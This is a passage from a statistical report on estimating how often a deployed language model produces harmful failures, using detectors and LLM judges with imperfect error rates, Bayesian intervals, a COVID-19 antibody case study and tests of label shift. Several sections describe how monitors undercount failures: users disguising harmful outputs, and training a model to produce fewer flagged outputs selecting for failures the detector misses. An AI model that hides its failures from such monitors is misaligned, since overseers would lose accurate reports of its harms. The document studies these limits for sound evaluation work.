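A measured TPR can replace most of those labels. If a separate set of 200 labelled failures gives a TPR of 0.80, the developer can divide the 80 failures found by 0.80 to estimate a total of 100. This estimate has a standard error of about 6 failures and needs only 1,280 labels. The method does not use the FPR, but it assumes that the detector catches the same share of failures in deployment as in the labelled set. The developer can check that assumption with the unflagged sample. If the true TPR were only 0.40, the detector would have missed about 120 failures, and a sample of 32,000 unflagged outputs would have a 98% chance of containing at least one of them.

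The table compares the designs at 100 failures per million. The first four rows assume enough unlabelled traffic to know the flag rate precisely.

| Design | Labels for a standard error of 25 per million |
|---|---|
| Adjusted count | 2.5 million non-failures |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.6 million random outputs |
| Direct labelling | 160,000 random outputs |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 150,000 random outputs |
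| All flags and a sample of unflagged outputs | 33,000 |
| All flags, with a TPR from 200 labelled failures | 1,280 (standard error about 6) |

Some researchers label only the items that the detector flags. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an audit by Battaglia and colleagues of a classifier that identified remote jobs. They drew 1,000 job postings at random and read the 26 that the classifier had flagged. Nine were not remote, which gives an FPR of 0.009. In a random sample, reading the flagged postings is enough to measure the FPR, because an unflagged posting cannot be a false positive. But nobody read the other 974 postings, so the audit could not measure how many remote jobs the classifier missed. In a separate set of LinkedIn data, the same paper found that misses, rather than false positives, caused all of the bias in its results.

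If the developer uses the detector's flags to choose which outputs to label, it also needs to weight the labels before calculating error rates. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* recommends oversampling flagged patients when validating algorithms that search medical records for a disease. At a prevalence of 2%, a random sample of 500 patients contains only about ten with the disease, and if the algorithm catches nine of them, that is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from 60% to 99.5%. Oversampling finds more cases, but it distorts the raw rates. If the developer in the standing example labelled 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged outputs, the unweighted TPR would almost always be 100% and the unweighted FPR about 48%. Weighting each group by its share of all deployment outputs corrects this.

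### Sampling by score

Sampling probabilities can also depend on the detector's score instead of a single cut-off. Dobi and colleagues select content with a probability proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, then divide each selected item's contribution to the estimate by that probability. They add a small constant to the score so that low-scoring content can still be selected. In production, this method raised the share of violating content in the labelled sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation with a prevalence of about 0.5%, it narrowed the interval by 46% compared with sampling by views alone, which would need about 3.4 times as many labels to match it.

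Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power, 20% of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few violations with low scores had very little chance of selection, so any that were sampled received very large weights. Failures that the standing detector misses would cause the same problem.

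*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* instead skews how outputs are generated. It steers a model towards harmful responses, then reweights them by their probability under the original model. For individual prompts, this matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that such estimates can fall far below the true rate when the skewed sample misses some kinds of failure.

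## Confidence and credible intervals when prevalence may be zero

The usual confidence interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the adjusted count. Suppose the standing detector flags 1,080 of a million deployment outputs, 160 of 200 labelled failures and 10 of 10,000 labelled non-failures. The estimate is 100 failures per million with a standard error of 398, so the 95% interval runs from −680 to 880.

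The developer can cut off the impossible negative part of the interval. A more serious problem is that an unusually low number of false flags in the validation sample makes the estimate too high and the interval too narrow. Over repeated validation samples of 10,000 non-failures, the interval contains the true rate about 93% of the time. With 1,000 non-failures, it contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. Most of the misses come from samples with no false flags.

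The ordinary bootstrap resamples the observed data with replacement and takes the middle 95% of the recomputed estimates. When the estimated FPR is zero, this method also gives an estimate of zero in every resample.

Clipping adds another problem. With 10 false flags in 10,000, about 40% of the resampled estimates are negative and are set to zero, and the interval runs from 0 to about 820. With 20 false flags, clipping produces a zero-width interval, as in the study of authoritarian attitudes.

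### Intervals that allow for few errors

In 2014, Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel published a simple correction for disease surveys. They first add one correct and one incorrect result to each class of the validation sample, and about two positives and two negatives to the survey. They then apply the usual variance formula and shift the interval's centre slightly. The added results keep every estimated error rate above zero, so the FPR always contributes to the interval's width.

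The table compares 95% intervals, in failures per million, for two possible validation samples.

| Method | 10 false flags in 10,000 | No false flags in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal interval | −680 to 880 | 1,230 to 1,470 |
| Bootstrap with clipping | 0 to 820 | about 1,230 to 1,470 |
| Lang-Reiczigel, cut off at zero | 0 to 800 | 0 to 2,550 |

In the standing example, the Lang-Reiczigel interval contains the true rate about 96% of the time with 10,000 labelled non-failures and more than 99% of the time with 1,000, so it is wider than it needs to be with 1,000. Even if every flag were correct, 1,080 flags at a TPR of 0.80 would mean only 1,350 failures.

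Test inversion avoids the normal approximation. The developer tests whether the data are compatible with each possible value of π and keeps the values that pass. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, suggest doing this for π, the TPR and the FPR together, since a value of π is acceptable if it is compatible with the data for any plausible pair of TPR and FPR values.

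In the standing example, a prevalence of zero is well within the range consistent with the data. If there were no failures, the FPR would equal the flag rate, about 0.00108, and 10,000 labelled non-failures would produce 10.8 false flags on average, close to the 10 the developer saw. The upper limit on π depends on how low the FPR could plausibly be. If the FPR were below 0.00054, a validation sample would contain 10 or more false flags less than 5% of the time. At an FPR of 0.00054, the flags that are not false positives would correspond to about 670 failures per million, which is the one-sided 95% upper limit if the flag rate and TPR are treated as known.

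A developer with no trustworthy estimate of the FPR can still set an upper limit on the failure rate by counting every flag as a failure. Dividing a 97.5% upper limit for the flag rate by a 97.5% lower limit for the TPR gives at most about 1,550 failures per million, with at least 95% confidence. This limit holds whatever the FPR is, but it assumes that the TPR is the same in deployment as in the labelled data.

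### The joint Bayesian model

A Bayesian analysis treats π, the TPR and the FPR as three unknowns and estimates them together. Gelman and Carpenter set out the model for disease tests. In the present notation, with X flags among N deployment outputs, x₀ among n₀ labelled non-failures and x₁ among n₁ labelled failures, it is

X ~ Binomial(N, π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)
x₀ ~ Binomial(n₀, FPR)
x₁ ~ Binomial(n₁, TPR).

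The developer also chooses a prior distribution for each unknown, which describes what values are plausible before seeing the data. The posterior distribution is proportional to the priors multiplied by the three binomial likelihoods. Since the priors allow only values between 0 and 1, π cannot be negative.

Gelman and Carpenter fit the model in Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics. With uniform priors on the TPR and FPR, simple simulation also works:

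1. Draw a flag rate from Beta(1 + X, 1 + N − X), an FPR from Beta(1 + x₀, 1 + n₀ − x₀) and a TPR from Beta(1 + x₁, 1 + n₁ − x₁).
2. Compute π = (flag rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR), and discard the draw if the result is not between 0 and 1.
3. Weight each remaining draw by the prior density at that π, divided by TPR − FPR.
4. Read the median and limits of π from the weighted draws.

In the standing example, step 2 discards nearly half of the draws, and the remaining draws make up the whole distribution. Clipping would instead keep the discarded draws and set them to zero.

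With a uniform prior on π, the posterior median is about 265 failures per million and the 95% upper limit is about 670. The upper limit is close to the one from test inversion. The median is well above the adjusted count of 100 because the model excludes negative values.

A central 95% posterior interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, so its lower limit is above zero whatever the data. The lower limit here, about 13 per million, is therefore not evidence of failures. The developer can avoid suggesting that it is by reporting an upper limit or the shortest interval containing 95% of the probability.

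### How far the answer depends on the prior

Developers usually expect failures to be rare, so a uniform prior, which makes 50% as plausible as 0.01%, does not describe their beliefs. A Beta(1, b) prior puts most of its weight near zero and has a mean of 1/(1 + b). The table shows results for the same data under such priors, with uniform priors on the TPR and FPR. All figures are failures per million.

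| Prior on π | Upper limit before the data | Posterior median | Upper limit after the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 950,000 | 265 | 670 |
| Beta with mean 1,000 | 3,000 | 225 | 620 |
| Beta with mean 100 | 300 | 68 | 270 |
| Beta with mean 10 | 30 | 7 | 30 |

The data rule out rates far above 700 per million, so the first two priors lead to similar upper limits. The data barely distinguish between rates below that. With a prior mean of 100 per million, running the detector lowers the upper limit only from 300 to 270, and with a prior mean of 10 the limit stays at 30.

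A developer who reported only "at most 30 failures per million, with 95% probability" would therefore be repeating the prior. Readers could see this if the developer published the upper limit from both before and after the data. More labels would reduce the dependence on the prior. With the 2.5 million labelled non-failures that a precise adjusted count needs, the upper limit would be about 180 under the uniform prior and about 160 under the prior with a mean of 100.

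The prior on the FPR can matter too. A uniform prior has roughly the effect of adding one false flag to the validation sample. This changes the estimate little if the sample has 10 false flags, but a lot if it has 1,000 non-failures and no false flags. In the second case, uniform priors on both π and the FPR give a posterior median of about 850 failures per million and a central 95% interval from about 60 to 1,370. That interval contains the true rate, unlike the normal interval. Replacing the uniform prior on the FPR with Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common default, raises the median to about 1,150.

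### The Santa Clara antibody study

The best-documented dispute over such an interval concerns a COVID-19 antibody study in Santa Clara County, California. In early April 2020, Eran Bendavid and colleagues at Stanford University tested 3,330 volunteers recruited through Facebook. Fifty of them, or 1.5%, tested positive.

Bendavid and colleagues adjusted for differences in sex, ethnicity and postcode between the volunteers and the county, and reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected. That was 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. These figures implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of those infected, compared with estimates of 0.5% to 1% from places with larger outbreaks.

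The researchers had little evidence about the test's false positive rate. The test gave correct negative results for 399 of 401 samples from people who could not have had the virus, for an estimated specificity of 99.5%, but the researchers' interval for the specificity went down to 98.1%. At 98.1%, 3,330 uninfected people would produce about 63 positive results on average, more than the 50 observed, so false positives alone could explain the whole result.

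The adjusted prevalence estimate, before any demographic weighting, is about 1.2%. A normal interval that includes uncertainty in both error rates runs from about 0.2% to 2.2%, which narrowly excludes zero. A significance test based on the counts does not exclude zero. If nobody had been infected, the volunteers and the 401 known negatives would have had the same chance of testing positive, and two or fewer of the positives would have fallen among the known negatives about 7% of the time. The normal approximation is least reliable at the lower end of the interval, which determines whether zero is excluded, because the false positive rate is estimated from only two false positives.

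Gelman and Carpenter fitted the joint model with uniform priors, using the original specificity data and a sensitivity of 103 out of 122. Their shortest 95% interval for the infection rate was 0 to 1.8%. Gelman and Vehtari (2022) repeated the calculation with longer simulations in a later notebook, *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*, and got 0.09% to 1.84%. The difference at the lower end has no practical importance.

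These intervals describe the volunteers, while the original 2.5% to 4.2% describes the county after weighting, which nearly doubled the estimated rate. Multiplying the Bayesian interval by the same factor of about 1.9 would give roughly 0 to 3.4%. The reanalysis is therefore consistent with much of the original range, but also with any lower rate. The weighting could not correct for people volunteering because they had been ill.

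### When specificity varies between studies

Bendavid and colleagues responded on 27 April with a revised preprint that pooled 13 sets of specificity data and three of sensitivity data. The test was negative for 3,308 of 3,324 known negatives. Gelman (2020), in *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study*, gives their new interval as 0.7% to 1.8%, before demographic weighting. Gelman's own model, pooling the data in the same way, gave 0.7% to 1.9%. The larger validation sample ruled out zero prevalence, assuming that every laboratory had the same error rates.

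The assumption of constant specificity doesn't fit the data. Seven of the 13 sets had no false positives in 2,412 samples, 1,102 of them from a single set. All 16 false positives came from the other six sets, which had 912 samples, and the worst set had 2 false positives in 31 samples. Gelman and Carpenter cite an analysis by the statistician William Fithian, who found that the data were incompatible with constant specificity and that the survey result no longer ruled out zero infections once specificity could vary.

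Gelman and Carpenter therefore used a hierarchical model, in which each study has its own specificity and sensitivity. On the log-odds scale, the specificities are normally distributed around a common mean with standard deviation σ, and so are the sensitivities. The Santa Clara survey's specificity and sensitivity come from the same distributions, so data from the other studies help estimate them but don't fully determine them.

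With weak priors on the two standard deviations, the 95% interval for the infection rate ran from 0% to 16%. The upper limit was high because three studies are too few to show how much sensitivity varies, so under these priors the test could have missed most infections in Santa Clara. Gelman and Carpenter considered this unrealistic and chose priors that favoured less variation, which narrowed the interval to 0.1% to 2.1%.

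They acknowledge that the choice of prior matters. The posterior median hardly changed across the priors they tried, but the upper limit became very high unless the prior restricted variation in sensitivity. They argue that every other method involves the same choice, and that treating all laboratories as identical amounts to setting both standard deviations to zero. This is a fair point, but their final interval still depends partly on judgement.

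Gelman and Vehtari detect such dependence by slightly strengthening or weakening the prior and the survey likelihood, one at a time, and measuring how much the posterior changes. In the hierarchical model with weak priors, the sensitivity index for the infection rate was 0.102 for the prior and 0.012 for the likelihood, which triggered the software's warning of a strong prior or weak data.

Gelman and Carpenter conclude that the data are consistent with the original claims, but also with an infection rate near zero. The rate could not have been exactly zero, because the county already had nearly a thousand confirmed cases, but they argue that the survey added little evidence about how many more infections there were.

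A detector's FPR can vary in the same way between languages, topics or versions of the monitored model. If its log-odds varied with a standard deviation of 0.3, the value Gelman and Carpenter used to set the scale of their stronger priors, an FPR of 0.001 would typically range from about 0.00074 to 0.00135. That variation alone would add a standard error of about 375 failures per million. Pooling millions of labels from other deployments would not reduce it, because the uncertainty is about this deployment's FPR, not the average.

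### Interval comparisons for quantifiers

Tasche's 2019 simulations show how much coverage an interval can lose by ignoring sampling error in the validation sample. Scores followed one normal distribution for positives and another for negatives. The validation sample had 33 positives and 67 negatives, and 20% of the 500 unlabelled items were positive. Five methods that treated the estimated error rates or score distributions as exact produced nominal 90% intervals that contained the true prevalence only 64% to 75% of the time. Bootstrapping the validation and unlabelled samples together raised coverage to between 91% and 95%, but increased the average interval length from about 8 percentage points to between 12 and 17.

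The bootstrap worked because the 67 labelled negatives typically included several false positives at the thresholds used for the adjusted counts, so the estimated FPR varied between resamples. At the standing detector's FPR of 0.001, 67 negatives would usually include no false positives.

Tasche also tested a prevalence of 5%, with 50 unlabelled items and a weak score. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the adjusted count averaged 13.4%, and about half the estimates were exactly 0% or 100%. Tasche attributes this bias to clipping. The bootstrap intervals had 98% coverage but averaged 58 percentage points in length. Maximum likelihood did better, averaging 8.3%, with intervals 33 points long and 92% coverage. Intervals from matching histograms with eight bins had only 62% coverage.

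One of Tasche's negative results matters especially for enriched data. An "error-adjusted" bootstrap that other researchers had proposed had about 94% coverage when 33% of the training items and 20% of the test items were positive. When 67% of the training items were positive, coverage fell to between 14% and 22%. A method can therefore pass a test with a small change in prevalence and fail badly after a large one. (Each coverage figure comes from 100 simulations, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.)

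### Bayesian quantifiers

*Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2023) extends the joint model to any number of classes. The unknowns are the class frequencies in the labelled and unlabelled data and the probability of each verdict for each true class. The paper proves that the counts of verdicts contain all the information needed to fit the model, so once the outputs have been counted, fitting takes no longer for a billion of them than for a thousand.

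Their model also works when the detector cannot tell two classes apart, in which case the confusion matrix has no inverse. The posterior for each of those classes stays wide, because the data contain no information about how to divide the total between them.

Ziegler and Czyż prove that the most probable value under the posterior converges on the truth as the labelled and unlabelled samples grow, but only if every class has a true frequency above zero. The theorem therefore does not cover a deployment without failures. In simulations with five classes, 1,000 labelled items and 500 unlabelled ones, their point estimates had errors similar to those of black-box shift estimation, and smaller errors when the detector had fewer possible verdicts than there were classes. These comparisons did not measure the coverage of intervals. In the simulations that varied prevalence, the rarest classes made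 up 2.5% of the data.

Igiraneza and colleagues built a Bayesian quantifier, Precise Quantifier, that uses the detector's scores instead of its verdicts. It divides the scores into eight bins with equal numbers of validation items, then estimates the share of each class in every bin together with the prevalence. They compared the width and coverage of its 90% intervals with those from Ziegler and Czyż's model and from bootstrapped versions of ten other methods.

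Precise Quantifier had the narrowest intervals, without losing coverage, when the detector separated the classes well or the validation sample was more than half as large as the test sample. With 16 or 32 bins, coverage sometimes fell below 90%. When Igiraneza and colleagues added a constant to every log-odds score, coverage also fell with bins of equal width but was unaffected with bins that held equal numbers of items.

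A deployment with a million outputs and 10,200 labels has a validation sample about 1% as large as the test sample, far from the conditions in which the method had an advantage. The method's default prior also adds the equivalent of one labelled non-failure to each bin. With 10,000 labelled non-failures, this is like adding 100 per million non-failures to every bin, including bins where only failures would normally score. That is a large addition when the prevalence is 100 per million.

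Of these three studies, only the one by Igiraneza and colleagues tested prevalences below 1% in its main experiments. Its simulations varied prevalence from 0 to 100% in steps of one percentage point, so zero was the only value below 1%, and it accounted for 10 of the 1,010 test sets. Some benchmark samples of 250 items may also have had prevalences below 1%. Because all the coverage figures are averages over the whole range, an interval method could fail on every test set with zero prevalence and lower the average by only one percentage point.

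### Constrained maximum likelihood for judges

Shen and colleagues jointly estimate a language model's failure rate and the judge's TPR and FPR by maximum likelihood. They restrict the TPR and FPR to 75% credible intervals, which they calculate from the human labels using a uniform prior.

On a dataset of toxic comments and another of unsafe model responses, the constraints reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and related methods, roughly the same reduction as 10% more labels would give. A second version splits the outputs into groups by the judge's confidence and estimates each group separately. It reduced the error by up to about 23% on the toxic comments and 30% on the unsafe responses, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. These figures measure the accuracy of the estimate, not the coverage of an interval.

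The main synthetic tests used failure rates between 40% and 60%, but Shen and colleagues also analyse rare failures. If a constraint fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values, the resulting bias does not shrink as the samples grow. When failures are rare, a mistake in the FPR matters far more than an equal mistake in the TPR, as with the adjusted count.

Their likelihood also assumes that the human labels come from a random sample of the model's outputs, so it treats the share of failures among the labels as evidence about π. If the labelled set were 200 failures and 10,000 non-failures chosen by class, that share would pull the estimate towards 2%. The developer would have to drop this part of the likelihood, and what remains is the likelihood of the joint Bayesian model.

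After that change, the constraints have no effect in the standing example. The model has three unknowns and three observed rates, so maximum likelihood fits the rates exactly and gives the adjusted count of 100 per million. The 75% interval for the FPR, about 0.0007 to 0.0015, contains the observed 0.001. A constraint could improve the estimate only if it came from other evidence about the FPR, such as earlier validation samples from the same kind of traffic.

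## When deployment failures differ from the labelled ones

The corrections described so far apply the detector's error rates on labelled data to the deployment, which is valid only under label shift. That assumption can break if failures change so that the detector catches a different share of them, or if ordinary outputs change so that it flags a different share of those.

Write ΔTPR and ΔFPR for the deployment rates minus the labelled ones. The expected flag rate is then FPR + J·π + π·ΔTPR + (1 − π)·ΔFPR, where FPR and J still come from the validation sample. Subtracting the FPR and dividing by J gives

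average estimate = π + [π·ΔTPR + (1 − π)·ΔFPR] / J.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* derives the same expression for a judge whose error rates come from the wrong model.

If only the TPR changes, the average estimate is π·(deployment TPR − FPR)/J, which is roughly proportional to the deployment TPR. If only the FPR changes, the estimate changes by about ΔFPR/J, however rare failures are. The table applies the formula to the running example, in which 100 outputs per million are failures and the developer corrects the estimate using a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.0010.

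| TPR in deployment | FPR in deployment | Expected flags per million | Average estimate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.0010 | 1,080 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 0.0010 | 1,020 | 25 |
| 0.80 | 0.0012 | 1,280 | 350 |
| 0.80 | 0.0009 | 980 | −25 |
| 0.20 | 0.0012 | 1,220 | 275 |

When the TPR falls from 0.80 to 0.20, the estimate drops by 75 per million. A fall in the FPR from 0.00100 to 0.00094 would have the same effect. Because the TPR must lie between 0 and 1, the average estimate stays between about zero and 1.25 times the true rate if the FPR is unchanged. A change in the FPR can shift the estimate by many times the true rate. In the last row, the rise in the FPR more than offsets the fall in the TPR, so the developer gets an estimate well above the true rate even though the detector misses four failures in five.

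At a prevalence of 20%, the change in the TPR has the larger effect instead. The same fall in the TPR would cut the estimate from 20% to 5%, while the same rise in the FPR would add only 0.02 percentage points.

### When failures respond to the detector

People who want harmful outputs and suspect that a detector is in use have a reason to change how those outputs look, while ordinary users do not. Evasion therefore mainly reduces the TPR, which lowers the estimated failure rate.

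To monitor product listings at Amazon, Sadinle and colleagues reuse error rates from an earlier audit, which is valid if defective listings keep showing the same signs of a defect. They attribute defects to honest mistakes, system errors and bad actors who corrupt information on purpose. The assumption is weakest for bad actors, who can change those signs in response to the checks, while the signs of an honest mistake may well stay the same for months.

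The TPR can fall even if nobody adapts. Suppose 100 users each cause one failure a month. The detector catches 95% of the 80 obvious failures and 20% of the 20 subtle ones, a TPR of 0.80. The developer suspends every user whose failure is caught, leaving 4 who cause obvious failures and 16 who cause subtle ones. Next month the detector catches about 7 of the 20 failures, a TPR of 0.35. If the adjusted count still uses a TPR of 0.80, it falls from 100 to 9, a drop of 91%, when failures actually fell by 80%. Training a model to produce fewer flagged outputs could select for missed failures in the same way.

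The estimate can also fall while failures rise. If failures double from 100 to 200 per million and the TPR drops from 0.80 to 0.20, the average estimate falls from 100 to 50. This happens whenever the gap between the deployment TPR and the FPR shrinks by a larger factor than the failure rate grows.

Flags alone cannot reveal which has happened. Suppose that last month 400 outputs per million were failures and the detector flagged about 1,320. Now it flags 1,079.9 on average. Two explanations fit:

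- fewer failures: 100 × 0.80 + 999,900 × 0.001 = 1,079.9
- better-hidden failures: 400 × 0.20075 + 999,600 × 0.001 = 1,079.9

If the outputs are independent, the number of flags has a binomial distribution that depends on π and the TPR only through the expected flag rate. Any given count is therefore equally likely under both explanations, and more traffic cannot distinguish them.

Scores may not help either. The TPR of 0.20075 results if 300 of the 400 failures have the same score distribution as non-failures, since the detector then flags an average of 100 × 0.80 + 300 × 0.001 = 80.3 failures. The deployment's overall score distribution is therefore the same as if it had only 100 failures, all of the labelled kind, and maximum likelihood and histogram matching would both converge on 100.

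This is an instance of a general limit. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* notes that nobody can infer prevalence from unlabelled data without assuming that the new population inherits something from the training population. The developer can, however, replace the assumption of a fixed TPR with a weaker one. If the deployment TPR lies between a and b, with a above the FPR, then π lies between

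(flag rate − FPR)/(b − FPR) and (flag rate − FPR)/(a − FPR).

With 1,079.9 flags per million, a known FPR of 0.001 and a TPR between 0.20 and 0.80, π is between 100 and 402 per million. If the TPR could be anything up to 1, the lower limit is 80 per million, but there is no useful upper limit, because every output could be a failure if the detector caught only 0.108% of them.

### Borrowing error rates from another model

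A developer who releases a new model often reuses the old detector and its old error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested this shortcut on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. A judge model then processed the reasoning for each answer, without the final choice, and classified whether it led to the correct option. Correct answers were the positive class, so the judge's TPR is the share of them that it accepted.

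The paper measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to a third of the questions and used them to correct both models' scores on the rest. On biology questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as judge, the corrected scores put Gemma 3 behind by 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). With Gemma 4 31B as judge, they put it behind by 21.8 points. Both intervals lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. The uncorrected scores also put Gemma 3 behind, but by less.

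The main reason was a difference in TPR. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Given this difference and a small one in the FPR, the bias formula predicts an error of about −46 points in Gemma's estimated accuracy. The actual error was −52 points.

Measuring the error rates separately for each model stopped the adjusted count from being confidently wrong, but its interval then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference, also with labels from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was about three times the true gap.

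The paper recommends checking two numbers before sharing error rates between models: J for each model, and ΔJ, the difference between them. For biology, both indicated a problem. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the interval for ΔJ excluded zero. For mathematics, both looked acceptable, with J between 0.40 and 0.67 and intervals for ΔJ that included zero. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 or 5.7 points behind Qwen, depending on the judge, when the models were actually 0.3 points apart. The intervals for both estimated gaps excluded zero. The paper therefore treats a small ΔJ as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

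One weakness of ΔJ is that it combines two changes that can offset each other. In engineering, Mistral Large wrongly accepted 36% of Gemma's incorrect answers and 20% of Qwen's, a difference well outside sampling error. It also accepted slightly more of Gemma's correct answers, which partly cancelled the difference in J, so the interval for ΔJ included zero. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 20.8 points ahead of Qwen, when the true gap was 1.2 points.

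ΔJ is nearly useless when failures are rare. If the TPR rises from 0.8000 to 0.8002 and the FPR from 0.0010 to 0.0012, ΔJ is exactly zero, but the estimated failure rate is too high by 250 per million. A developer also couldn't measure ΔJ precisely enough. With 200 labelled failures from each model, uncertainty in the TPR alone would give ΔJ a margin of error of about 0.08, which is 400 times the change in FPR that causes this error.

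A comparison between models can therefore reverse even when their values of J look almost identical. Suppose model A has 100 failures per million outputs and an FPR of 0.0010, while model B has 50 failures per million and an FPR of 0.0012, perhaps because it quotes harmful requests when refusing them. If the developer uses A's error rates for both models, the estimates average 100 failures per million for A and 300 for B. In a million outputs from each, B would have about 160 more flags than A, a difference of over three standard deviations, so the developer would confidently conclude that B was worse even though it fails half as often.

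### What tests of label shift can detect

Lipton and colleagues propose using an ordinary two-sample test to compare how often the detector gives each verdict in the labelled data and in deployment. Under label shift, and with an invertible confusion matrix, the verdict frequencies are equal if and only if the class frequencies are equal, so a difference shows that the prevalence has changed. Without label shift, some other change could have caused the difference.

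The test is bound to find a difference with enriched data, because the developer deliberately changed the prevalence. It is more useful for comparing two weeks of deployment, but an increase of 200 flags per million could mean 250 more failures or a rise in FPR from 0.0010 to 0.0012. A negative result is also inconclusive, because the verdict frequencies can match even when the outputs differ.

Lipton and colleagues also outline a way to check whether label shift holds. The developer reweights the labelled examples to match the class frequencies estimated for deployment, then compares their average features with those of the deployment data. If label shift holds, any remaining difference should be no larger than sampling error.

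Vaz and colleagues test the weaker assumption that the scores within each class keep their distribution, which makes the deployment scores a mixture of the two labelled distributions. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Find the mixture closest to the deployment scores, and record the remaining distance T between the two cumulative distributions.
2. Simulate many labelled and unlabelled samples in which the assumption holds, and compute T for each.
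3. Reject the assumption if the observed T is larger than nearly all the simulated ones.

The test needs scores rather than flags. With flags alone, if the flag rate is between the FPR and the TPR, some mixture reproduces it exactly, so T is zero whether or not the error rates have changed.

Even with scores, T can be zero when the assumption is false. In one of their simulations, labelled negatives had a mean score of 0 and positives a mean of 2, and the mean for deployment negatives varied. When it reached 2, all the deployment scores looked like those of positives, and the test rarely rejected the assumption. The prevalence estimate would have been close to 100%, when the true figure was 60%. The test also misses the 300 hidden failures in the earlier example, because their scores look like those of non-failures.

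Vaz and colleagues found that the test had high power in most other cases, but in those cases the score distribution of a whole class had shifted, and that class made up 40% of the unlabelled items. When failures are one in 10,000, a change in their appearance can move the cumulative distribution of all scores by at most 0.0001. Chance variation among 10,000 labelled non-failures produces gaps of around 0.01, so the test would miss the change. It would also miss a rise of 0.0002 in the FPR, even though that more than triples the estimate.

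### Experiments with other kinds of shift

Most evaluations of quantifiers change only the class proportions. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that other kinds of shift have received much less attention. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) used Amazon reviews of books and electronics to test six methods under several of these other shifts: classify and count, averaged probabilities, the adjusted version of each, histogram matching and EM. Each method used 5,000 training reviews to estimate the share of positive reviews in samples of 500.

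Under label shift, EM did best overall, with an average error that never exceeded five percentage points. The researchers then changed the mix of products, training on electronics reviews alone and testing on book reviews alone, with half the reviews positive in both sets. EM's estimates were off by 20 points on average, while estimates from averaging the predicted probabilities were off by 6.5. This is what the theory predicts for covariate shift.

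The advantage of averaging probabilities disappeared when the share of positives also changed. When the share of book reviews differed by 50 points between training and test, and the share of positives fell from 50% to 25%, averaging was off by 10 to 12 points and EM by about 2.

In another experiment, which comes closer to a change in the kinds of failure, González and colleagues varied only the number of positive book reviews, which changed the makeup of the positives but not of the negatives. Two-thirds of the training positives were about books, but the test samples with the fewest positives contained no positive book reviews. All four correcting methods became less accurate. The two uncorrected methods improved by luck, because the classifier missed more of the positive electronics reviews and this offset part of its overcount. When failures are rare, missed failures can offset little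 of the overcount. In the standing example, missing every failure would remove only 80 of the 1,080 flags.

The last experiment changed the definition of a positive review, for instance from three stars or more to four or more. Every method became less accurate as the difference between the definitions grew, and González and colleagues knew of no quantifier designed for this problem. A developer would face it after revising a content policy. Suppose the old policy counted 300 outputs per million as failures and the new one excludes 200 of them as borderline. If the detector and its error rates are based on the old policy, the estimate will stay at 300 per million when the correct rate is 100.

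González and colleagues conclude that correction can make an estimate worse and that there is no general way to identify which kind of shift has occurred. Their tests of shifts other than label shift used prevalences from 20% to 80%, so the errors they measured are little evidence of how large the errors would be when failures are rare.

### Checking the estimate with new labels

New labels from the deployment can show which error rate has changed. Reviewers who read every flagged output will notice a change in the FPR, but they can't tell from those outputs alone whether the TPR has changed. If they find 80 failures, there could have been 100 failures at a TPR of 0.80 or 400 at a TPR of 0.20.

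A random audit of unflagged outputs can distinguish the two cases. The detector misses 20 failures per million outputs in the first case and 320 in the second, so the chance that a sample of 10,000 unflagged outputs contains at least one failure is 18% in the first case and 96% in the second. The audit only works if reviewers recognise the failures the detector misses.

Vaz and colleagues suggest averaging the adjusted count with the failure rate in a random labelled sample, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller estimated error. In their tests at a prevalence of 30%, even 10 to 50 new labels could help. But the weights are calculated as if the old error rates still hold. Suppose the FPR has risen to 0.0012 and the developer has 10,000 new labels. If the old validation sample had 10,000 non-failures, the adjusted count gets about 6% of the weight and adds a bias of 15 per million.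 With 2.5 million non-failures, it gets about 81% of the weight and adds a bias of about 200 per million. The larger validation sample makes the combined estimate worse because it measures the outdated FPR more precisely, which gives the adjusted count more weight.

The developer can also run a second detector that uses different evidence, such as user reports, and have reviewers check the flags from both. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by capturing two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. Suppose the first detector finds 80 real failures, the second finds 200, and 40 are in both groups. The first detector caught 40 of the second's 200, so its TPR is about 0.20 and the estimated total is 80/0.20 = 400 failures.

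This calculation assumes that the two detectors miss failures independently. Two similar language-model judges could miss many of the same ones. Suppose both miss the same 300 of the 400 failures. Of the remaining 100, one catches 80 and the other 90, with 72 in common. The estimate is then 80 × 90/72 = 100 instead of 400, and the agreement between the detectors makes it look well supported.

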